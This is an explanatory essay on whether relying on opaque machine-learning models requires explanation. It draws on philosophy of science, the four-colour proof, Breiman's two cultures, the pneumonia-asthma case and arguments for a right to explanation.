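# Opaque learned models and human understanding: whether responsible use requires explanation, and what people can understand without it

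## What it means for a learned model to be opaque

In machine learning, a computer works out a program's settings from examples, where a programmer would otherwise write them by hand. The result is a learned model, a function from inputs to outputs that has been fitted to data. Banks use learned models to judge loan applications, and doctors use them to look for skin cancer in photographs. Many of these models are opaque, which means, roughly, that the people relying on them cannot follow how an input led to an output. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether anyone may responsibly rely on such a model without an explanation, and about how much people can come to understand by using a model they cannot follow. The answers to both questions depend largely on what is opaque and to whom.

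### From two inputs to millions of weights

American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Dressel and Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that a simple linear predictor with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. The inputs were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

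A linear predictor multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With invented numbers, such a rule might be:

score = 1 + 0.2 × (prior convictions) − 0.05 × (age in years)

Suppose the rule predicts a new offence whenever the score is above zero. A 25-year-old with three convictions scores 1 + 0.6 − 1.25 = 0.35, so the rule predicts a new offence. A 40-year-old with the same record scores −0.4, so it predicts none. A person can also work out by hand what would have changed the prediction. Each extra conviction offsets four years of age, so the 40-year-old would need six convictions in total to score above zero. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation.

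It can also be a learned model, if an algorithm picks the three numbers by fitting them to past cases. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the general procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A list of adjustable numbers, or weights, *w*, determines a function *f*. Researchers choose a loss, which measures how far the prediction *f*(*x*) falls from the known outcome *y* of a past case *x*, often as the squared difference, (*f*(*x*) − *y*)². The algorithm starts from some initial weights, computes which small change to each would lower the average loss over the past cases, makes those changes, and repeats. The researchers then try the model on a test set of cases kept out of the fitting. If it does badly, they alter the set-up and train again. If the model gives probabilities, they can also check its calibration, which is how well those probabilities match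 observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the cases scored 70% should turn out positive.

A neural network comes out of the same procedure with a much longer function. Its basic unit, the neuron, does something close to what the two-input rule does. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function σ that acts as a kind of threshold:

output = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ)

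The outputs of each layer of neurons become the inputs to the next, through many layers, and there are millions of weights or more.

Developers can usually print all of those weights. Kathleen Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that a person with the weights and an input image could in principle trace each neuron's response through the layers of a smaller network to the final classification. The person would still not know why the network had classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron had contributed. They would lack mechanistic transparency, which is knowledge of how a model's internal parts turn an input into an output.

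A network is hard to understand partly because its weights interact. In the scoring rule, an extra conviction adds 0.2 whatever the defendant's age, but in a network the effect of changing one weight depends on many others. The quantities that the weights multiply also often have no name. The scoring rule multiplies years of age by 0.05, whereas a weight deep inside a network multiplies the output of another neuron, which may not correspond to anything a specialist would recognise. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) locate the difficulty in matching the activity of the neurons to features that people see in the data, which scientists cannot easily do even when they know all the parameters.

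Stein and Raidl distinguish learning opacity, where researchers do not understand how the weights evolved during training, from prediction opacity, where they do not know which real-world patterns the trained model encodes. Florian Boge similarly distinguishes how a network learns from what it learns. Full access to the training run does not remove learning opacity, because small differences in the starting weights or the data can make training turn out differently.

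### Opaque to whom

Most later writers start from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind and held that computational methods make people less central to the pursuit of knowledge. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to X at time *t* if at least one of its epistemically relevant elements is unknown to X at *t*. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

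The definition mentions a person and a time because the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another, or opaque to someone now and clear to them later. Essential opacity is still relative to a person, but not to a time. A computation that no human could survey might be completely clear to another kind of knower.

Whether a model is opaque depends largely on what counts as "epistemically relevant", which Humphreys leaves open, saying that it will vary with the kind of process. In his example, one reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to matter. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) defines a relevant element as one that the person could cite to explain some other element or the final output, so different people need different elements. A teller using a bank's loan model has to know what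 goes in the income field and which output to pass on, and has no use for a printout of the weights. An engineer who wants to improve the model needs much more than that printout, because they have to find the internal variables that drive the model's behaviour.

Zednik takes "impossible" in Humphreys's account of essential opacity to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better techniques of analysis could reduce the number of systems that count as essentially opaque. Creel objects to Humphreys's emphasis on speed. Even trivial calculations run too fast for a person to follow live, but the person can read the log afterwards. The obstacle is length, because checking every step of some programs would take longer than a human life. Even someone who finished might not see how the steps combine.

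Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from a person's limitations. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because although the number of weights is a property of the network, it is an obstacle only to someone who cannot take in that many.

A more practical worry about Humphreys's definition is that it is all or nothing. One unknown relevant element makes a process opaque, so a program with a single obscure line counts as opaque, just as a network with a billion weights does. Claus Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This graded notion allows comparisons, which someone choosing between two models usually needs. For most purposes, opacity can be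 defined as a person's inability, which comes in degrees, to know the steps of a process that matter for judging its result.

None of these definitions applies only to computers. According to a March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense, and partly opaque to themselves. The post describes much opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of inspecting the process behind it.

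### Where opacity comes from, and what can be transparent

In 2016, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, lack of technical skill, and scale and complexity (summarised in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or a competent adviser makes up for a lack of skill, but these remedies do little about scale and complexity.

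People often cite COMPAS as an inscrutable algorithm. Doboszewski and Elder report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin classes it as a black box because it is proprietary, and that its documentation suggests it is not too complicated to follow. If so, the company could end much of the opacity by publishing the formula. Publishing a large network would not have the same effect, because its developers already have everything there is to publish and still find it opaque.

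Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency, based on what a person knows about a system. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with a particular machine and data. A person can have any of these without the others.

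Her examples show why the levels need separating. Cosmologists knew the algorithm for computing certain well-understood quantities, but they discovered errors in the code only by comparing the results of the two standard software packages they used. In telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this fault.

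Run transparency matters for short rules too. Creel notes that risk scores often use a person's number of prior arrests, and that in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the data bring that bias into the score. The same concern applies to convictions, which generally begin with an arrest. A defendant could recompute the two-input score by hand and still not know how the figures behind it were produced.

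### The model, the output and the world

When people say they do not understand a learned model, they may mean several things. Suppose a network labels photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. A person may not understand how the network sorts photographs in general, why it labeled a particular photograph "melanoma", or melanoma itself, the part of the world that the output is about.

Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others. Creel discusses Ray Fair's classic political science model, in which a strong economy outweighs other factors and the party in power wins re-election. The model is easy to follow and the correlation is fairly robust. Yet political scientists did not consider it a satisfying theory. It left out the processes by which a good economy turns into votes, so understanding the model was not enough to understand the elections.

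One of the main disputes in the field is whether people can come to understand the world through a model they do not understand. Emily Sullivan holds that they can. As Beisbart and Räz present her view, the limit on understanding is link uncertainty, which is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is used to study. For example, if independent medical evidence connects the features that a network used to study melanoma responds to with the disease itself, the obscurity of the network's weights need not matter much.

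This rests on an older distinction between knowing that something is so and understanding why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) observes that a person can know it is raining by opening their eyes, yet have no idea why or when it will stop. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, gives the example of an eclipse, which someone can know occurred without understanding why. On one prominent view, which Grimm traces back to Aristotle, what understanding adds is knowledge of the cause.

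On many accounts, to understand something is to grasp how things depend on one another, so that one can say what would change if something else did. The reader of the two-input rule understands the rule in this sense, and can say how many convictions would have tipped the 40-year-old's score, but may not understand why people reoffend. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding, the "aha" experience, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding itself. This is a reason for caution about any explanation whose main merit is that people like it.

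### Three claims that are hard to hold together

With these distinctions in place, the central problem can take the form of three claims:

1. Opaque models give us knowledge.
2. Responsible reliance on a result requires grasping the grounds for it.
3. Nobody can grasp the grounds for an opaque model's results.

Each claim is plausible on its own. Networks often correctly classify photographs they have never processed before. People expect a doctor or a judge to be able to give reasons, and *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the whole worry about opacity to this human practice of explaining and justifying decisions. The claim that nobody can grasp the grounds seems to follow from essential opacity.

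The three claims contradict one another only if people may responsibly rely on whatever they know. Someone could reject that assumption and keep all three, but would then have to accept that people know some things they cannot responsibly rely on.

Some positions give up the claim that opaque models provide knowledge, at least where the stakes are high. Rudin advises building interpretable models instead of opaque ones, which removes the need to defend what people learn from an opaque model. The COMPAS result gives her limited support. A two-input rule nearly matched the COMPAS program, but the program was itself no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise, and a photograph of a mole is harder to reduce to two numbers. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) raises a related doubt about science: if no one can tell how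 a network represents a phenomenon, scientists lack control over what its outputs mean.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually gives true results, whether or not the believer can follow that process. They therefore reject the requirement to grasp the grounds, if "grounds" means the model's inner steps. People trusted microscopes, for example, without knowing much optics. Doboszewski and Elder accept a version of this view for astronomy, provided that other methods supply independent checks. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) keeps the requirement but divides the labour. Experts produce the evidence that a model is reliable, and the people its outputs affect are entitled to assurance that the evidence exists and meets proper standards. Maya Krishnan weakens the requirement by arguing that the goals people want interpretability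 for, such as detecting discrimination, can be stated and pursued without it.

Much work in computer science has challenged the claim that nobody can grasp the grounds. One approach is post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction produced after the model is trained, usually by a separate method. Such an account helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did. Another approach is to study the network's internal parts directly. Creel also challenges the claim, arguing that partial transparency of the right kind can be enough for a given task. Sullivan's position is harder to classify, because she leaves the mechanism opaque and looks for the grounds in the evidence linking model and phenomenon, which people can examine.

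Much of this depends on whether "grounds" means the steps by which a network turned one photograph into one label, or its record on thousands of photographs whose correct labels doctors already knew. A person can know the record well without knowing the steps. Whether the record is enough may depend on what the person has to do, such as choosing a model for a hospital or telling one patient why she needs surgery.

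None of the three claims addresses who decides what a result is for. A score of 0.35 does not determine whether a defendant goes home. Somebody chose to predict reoffending and set the threshold at zero, and a judge has to decide what a score above it justifies. *Interpretive agency* here means people's power to set the question, decide what a result means and what it justifies, and contest it. This is a working definition, and the boundaries of that power are open to argument. Transparency does not guarantee this power, since a defendant may be able to recompute the score exactly but have no way to get a wrongly recorded conviction removed from the file.

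## Computer proofs, simulations and predictive statistics, 1976 to 2011

Long before neural networks were in common use, people had to decide whether to accept results they could not check for themselves. Mathematicians faced this choice in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used computers to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour.

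### What the computer checked

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. To show that no such map can exist, Appel and Haken needed a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, with two properties. The list had to be *unavoidable*, meaning that the supposed map must contain at least one configuration on it. Each configuration also had to be *reducible*, meaning that it cannot occur in such a map.

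A country with three neighbours is an easy reducible case. We can remove the country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a supposed proof that used similar arguments for countries with two, three, four and five neighbours. His argument for five neighbours was wrong, but no one pointed this out in print for 11 years. Appel and Haken repaired that case by examining about 1,500 larger configurations.

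To show that a list is unavoidable, they gave each country with *k* neighbours a "charge" of 6 − *k*. Kempe's valid results imply that every country in the supposed map has at least five neighbours and that the charges add up to exactly 12. Only countries with five neighbours start with a positive charge. If each of these gives 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours, the total is still 12, so some country must end up positive. A country with five neighbours keeps some charge only if it borders a country with five or six. A country with eight starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative, as do countries with more than eight. A country with seven can become positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, and then two of those six must border each other. Every such map therefore contains two adjacent five-neighbour countries,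 or a five-neighbour country next to a six-neighbour one.

That list is unavoidable, but its two configurations are not reducible. Appel and Haken kept changing the rules for moving charge until every configuration on the resulting list was reducible. The final procedure had 487 rules, and they examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, according to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

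A computer program checked that each configuration was reducible by going through the colourings of the ring of countries around it, to establish that a colouring of a smaller map could always be turned into a colouring of the whole. A ring of 11 countries has 7,381 different colourings, and each extra country roughly quadrupled the computing time. The published proof relied on 1,482 reducible configurations, with rings of up to 14 countries, and the project used 1,200 hours on three computers. Checking one of the harder configurations by hand would have taken about five years of 40-hour weeks. The journal's referees checked the charge argument on paper, but used an independent program to check reducibility.

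### Whether the proof was an experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this brought experiment into mathematics. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his reasoning. Proofs had traditionally been convincing, and mathematicians could state them formally and survey them, meaning go through them. Nobody could survey the reducibility calculations, but mathematicians accepted them because they trusted the computer, and that trust rested on empirical facts about machines and programs. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem only *a posteriori*, or partly from experience, whereas philosophers had usually taken mathematical knowledge to be *a priori*, or justified by reasoning alone.

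Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a whole argument and sometimes for checking every step. The difference matters here because the proof's plan is fairly clear. A mathematician can see why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would settle the question, even though no one can check all the reductions.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that the empirical element was real but not new, since anyone who relies on a long calculation, by hand or machine, trusts that it was carried out properly. In the same year, Paul Teller accused Tymoczko of confusing a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a reader cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Womack (1993) argued similarly in *The Crucial Role of Proof*.

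In 1998 Tyler Burge went further and denied that the knowledge was empirical at all. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his answer by comparison with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof relies on her memory of having proved a lemma that morning. She does not test her memory first, and its reliability is not a premise of her proof. Burge held that people are entitled to trust such aids to reasoning unless they have a reason for doubt. He counted Appel and Haken's computer among these aids because it carried out reasoning that they understood and could in principle have done themselves. Trusting a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning.

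The main question is whether the computer's reliability is one of the grounds for the theorem or only a condition for having access to those grounds. Burge's view seems the better account of how mathematicians treat their own memories, but it covers only machines whose method the user understands. Burge considered a genius whose explanations nobody can follow, and thought that a strong track record would give people inductive evidence for the genius's claims, but not the kind of warrant Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey think the same is true of neural networks. Even if a network had never been wrong about whether a graph was four-colourable, its output for a new graph would not be part of the user's own reasoning, because the user would not know what method it had applied.

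The certainty of the four-colour theorem is a separate matter. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. A later discovery supports his view. In the 1980s an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the charge argument, the part of Appel and Haken's work done by hand, and they were able to correct it.

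Many mathematicians were also unhappy that a calculation over 1,482 cases could establish that four colours suffice without giving anyone much sense of why. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

### Simulations and microscopes

Computer simulations raised the problem again in a harder form. For instance, physicists use Monte Carlo methods to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. The program follows millions of imaginary particles, draws each collision at random, and counts the particles that come out on the other side, but nobody reads through the particles' individual histories. Humphreys, whose definitions of opacity came out of this work, observed that most steps of many simulations "are not open to direct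 inspection and verification". According to Crooked Timber, he saw about thirty years ago that the debate over such simulations might also apply to neural networks, since physicists had used the simulations even though they were inscrutable.

Appel and Haken's result was right if their program and machine worked properly, but a simulation can run without a fault and still be wrong about the world, because its equations leave something out or its approximations are too coarse. So even if Burge is right about computers, his argument supports trusting only the calculation. Climate modellers also do not always know which features of a model account for its successes and failures, as the philosopher Eric Winsberg writes in a passage quoted by Doboszewski and Elder. A model might then match past temperatures because two of its errors cancel out, and fail when only one of them changes.

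A common reply is that scientists have always trusted instruments they did not fully understand. Microscopists worked for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained, in the 1870s, how diffraction forms the image. Doboszewski and Elder cite Ian Hacking's 1983 discussion of microscopes for this point. Hacking gave practical reasons for trusting microscopes. Technicians can draw a lettered grid, shrink it photographically until it is invisible, and see the same grid through the microscope. Biologists can also find the same small bodies in blood platelets with an electron microscope and with a fluorescence microscope. Because the two work by quite different physical processes, they would be unlikely to produce the same illusion.

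The comparison fits wherever people can make checks like these. The referees' second program served as the second microscope, and a test set of cases with known answers is rather like the grid. But light from a specimen passes through the microscope, so the image depends on the specimen. A simulated star has no such connection with a real one, and its behaviour depends on the programmers' assumptions. Researchers have to compare it with separate observations, and sometimes there are too few to help. Doboszewski and Elder regard simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy as opaque in a way that does matter, and think that machine-learning methods that depend on those simulations could inherit the problem.

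A learned model is connected to the world through its data, but the reason a microscope's test results carry over to new cases doesn't apply to it. A correct image of a known grid is good evidence that the microscope's images of cells are also correct, because the same optics forms both. A model that has passed its test on one hospital's patients may have relied on something peculiar to that hospital.

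### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the data-modelling culture assume a formula for how nature produced the data, with some random noise, then estimate its parameters and test how well it fits. Members of the algorithmic culture treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on data not used to fit it. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and thought their loyalty to it was harming the field. When he described his decision-tree method to a friend at Berkeley in the late 1970s, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

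One of Breiman's examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 had died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that every patient would survive would have been wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model that turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, was wrong 17.4% of the time. Breiman's own method, the random forest, was wrong 12.3% of the time. It grows many decision trees, each on a random resample of the patients and with a random choice of variables at each branching, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Nobody can follow the result, and Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability, compared with an A+ for single trees.

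He also claimed that the forest was the better source of information about the disease. The regression's coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. To find which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled one variable's values at a time among the held-out patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%. Using both did no better because they were highly correlated. Using variable 12 alone also lowered the regression's error, to 15.7%.

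The gap between regression and forest is small, about eight patients in 155, but the example weakens the idea that people can learn from any model they can read. Breiman's broader evidence was the Rashomon effect, which he named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting equations usually predict almost equally well but imply that different variables matter. Following one of these equations from start to finish does not help anyone decide whether it is the right one. Opaque models have the same problem. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

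In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, David Cox accepted that pure prediction is sometimes best, for example in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Past records do not directly show this, and Cox thought that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about such cases.

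Bradley Efron's reply was friendlier but made a similar point. He wrote that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who assembled the hepatitis study also wanted to understand the disease. "Prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient," he said. Efron also asked in what sense variable 12 was "important". In his earlier analysis of resampled data, variable 12 or 17 had appeared in 60% of the samples, and variable 19 in 59%.

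Breiman conceded that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition, but he maintained that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith people can put in the variables it identifies as important. That is reasonable as a warning against inaccurate models, but accurate prediction does not establish what causes an outcome. Shuffling variable 12 shows how much the forest's predictions depend on it. It does not show whether a treatment that changed variable 12 would save a patient, which a person who understood the disease could tell.

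### Anderson's claim that theory had become unnecessary

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, took the case for prediction much further in his essay *The End of Theory*. He argued that with enough data, correlation is sufficient and scientists can stop looking for models. He cited Google, which ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links without any account of why one page was better than another. He also cited the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air in bulk. Venter could infer a new species from a sequence unlike anything in the databases, without knowing what the organism looked like or how it lived.

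Both examples rely on more theory than Anderson acknowledged. Counting links is a sensible way to rank pages only if people tend to link to pages they find worthwhile. An unfamiliar sequence is evidence of a new species only because biologists already know how DNA relates to species. Breiman's own practice also counts against Anderson. In the 1970s he built a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. With data on 30,000 compounds, the tree reached 95% accuracy. But its questions came from a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions that drew on research into the patterns chlorine produces in a spectrum. When Cox remarked that he would rather start from a question than from data, Breiman answered that he had never worked on a project that began with data and no objective.

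This objection defeats the claim that data can replace theory altogether, but not Breiman's more modest position that people who have used what they know to choose the inputs and the target may not need a theory of what happens in between.

### The position by 2011

By 2011 nobody had serious grounds for doubting the four-colour theorem. Neil Robertson and colleagues had published a new computer-assisted proof in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed one that a proof assistant checked in full. But people still could not check any proof of it without a computer, and philosophers still disagreed about whether knowledge of the theorem was a priori.

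Statisticians broadly accepted tests on held-out cases as a way to judge predictions, but not Breiman's view that prediction matters more than explanation. *Remembering Leo Breiman*, a memorial essay of January 2011, called his paper's attitude "even less fortunate today" than in 2001. In 2021 Robert Kass, in *The Two Cultures*, still thought that Breiman had mistaken one part of science for the whole.

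The value of an explanation to the people who receive it was also unsettled. In his rejoinder, Breiman described a computer scientist who managed investments with large neural networks. To satisfy clients, he showed them simple trees fitted to the networks' inputs and outputs. "Keeps them happy!" the computer scientist said. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, had objected that his firm's models were both accurate and interpretable. Breiman thought them an exception, and wrote that in credit rating accuracy comes first and interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed", though it might matter more to someone refused a loan.

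## The demand for explanations since 2015 and what the law requires

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American medical project trained neural networks to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They found the networks more accurate than anything else they tried but refused to use them on patients, because they put interpretability ahead of the accuracy that Breiman prized. Their reasons became widely known in 2015, when Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the project's data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

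### Asthma and pneumonia

The project's aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. The researchers compared models by their AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5. The networks scored 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but led by only about 0.02 on another.

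The researchers had also tried a method that produces readable if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. They also tended to seek care sooner, according to slides by Caruana (2017). A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

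The researchers found the asthma pattern in the rules and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too, though some retellings credit the network with revealing it. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other patterns that were absent from the rules. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. So the researchers went ahead with logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

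In 2015 Caruana and colleagues tried a more flexible kind of interpretable model on the dataset where the networks' lead had been small. It adds up separate contributions from single variables and from a few pairs of variables:

risk score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows a doctor how the score changes with one variable, such as age or temperature. Each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of variables, such as age and cancer. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the total score to a probability of death. The starting value β₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else contributed, an 86-year-old with such a fever would score at least about −0.85, a risk of roughly 30% or more.

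The data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 variables for each. The researchers fitted the models to about 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. They ran the same comparison on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
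| LogitBoost (many small trees added together) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table contains no neural network, but if the earlier networks' lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression held here, they would score roughly 0.86, about the same as the best additive model. On these data, at least, people lost almost no predictive performance by insisting on a model they could read.

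The new model contained the asthma pattern too, and a doctor could delete or redraw that curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the model's predicted risk of death, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had recognised these two patterns in the 1990s, so the researchers had been right to suspect that asthma was not the only misleading one.

Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed this, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care. Cox had warned Breiman about predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, and this is a clear case. The model correctly estimated who would die under normal care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model correct for an insurer's purposes but unsafe for treatment decisions.

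Reading a model helps only someone who knows enough medicine to find a curve suspicious, and even doctors might well miss a harmful pattern that matched their expectations. Larger models are also harder to read. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers illustrated it by showing the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Still, the pneumonia case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal dangers that can't be seen in accuracy figures. Anyone could have asked in advance what treatment the patients had received, but the researchers learned which conditions to ask about by reading the models.

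### Weinberger on knowledge without understanding

The writer David Weinberger drew a different lesson from the success of neural networks. In an April 2017 essay, which he introduced in the blog post *Alien knowledge* (2017), he started from Plato's idea that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it has a justification, so a lucky guess about a horse race does not count. Weinberger argued that when a neural network is right, the justification is the model itself, which no human mind can take in. People must then either give up this knowledge or stop thinking of knowledge as something in their heads. He expected them to give it up in some areas, where using it would do too much social harm, and to rely on it more and more in others. By 2019 he was saying that relying on it meant giving up "our insistence on always understanding our world", in the words of the Berkman Klein Center's *Machine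 Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019).

Weinberger's main example was AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which trained on 30 million positions from human games and beat one of the world's best players. He claimed that it could not supply practical maxims that a person could learn from, and that even someone who could work through all its weights would learn nothing about how to play.

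AlphaGo produced no maxims or reasons for its moves, but people could learn by watching it and testing what it played. A press report quoted in Afflictor's *Amazing. Strange. Alien* describes players trying out the three-three invasion, a move it often played, in tournaments. They were not yet winning consistently with it, and some of the program's other moves baffled even the best players.

The wider argument has a gap. Weinberger accepted that AlphaGo's victories show that its output is very likely knowledge. If that record of victories justifies trusting the next move, then the justification is not hidden in the weights, because anyone can understand the record. People still don't understand why the move is good, which is a real loss, but a smaller one than losing the justification.

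### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating schoolteachers, and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Their complaint was partly about fairness and would have had some merit even if the scores had been accurate, so the moral case for explanation is distinct from the safety case.

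In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases the moral case for explanations on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan how to meet their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes. This ability matters most when institutions have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. She argues that explanations are necessary to protect it and that institutions can provide them with a tolerable burden.

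In her view, people need more than evidence of unfairness to contest a decision. Kyle Behm applied for low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Applicants without a lawyer in the family would probably not have known how to use the same information. To contest a rejection, they need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

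Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions for the rule behind a decision and the reasons for that rule. People also need general facts about causes to plan, such as what tends to make borrowers repay. She does not ask for the steps a model took to reach a particular result. Most people lack the time and training to use such information alone, so she adds a right to free expert help, similar to a welfare caseworker's.

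The Australian government's "Robodebt" system looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. A hypothetical seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe back benefits from the months without work. Once this rule was public, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case. But the rule was simple arithmetic, and the problem was that people did not know about it.

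A neural network may have no rule to publish apart from the network itself. Vredenburgh proposes building a simpler model that imitates it, which is one of the post-hoc methods computer scientists have developed. If the imitation is poor, a rejected applicant may spend a year improving the wrong thing. She concedes that some systems allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations. Her argument does not require mechanistic transparency, but where the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing entitlements, she would prohibit an opaque procedure that leaves people no chance to learn how to comply.

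### What those in power owe the public

Seth Lazar thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. He argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent citizens can determine that it is. He imagines a town that has a computer pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. If one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot tell whether the order carries any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

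On this view, officials who govern with a learned model must be able to state which rules it is meant to apply, what data went into it, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised its use. They can do most of this from records and tests. Lazar says that citizens do not need technical explanations of how inscrutable models work.

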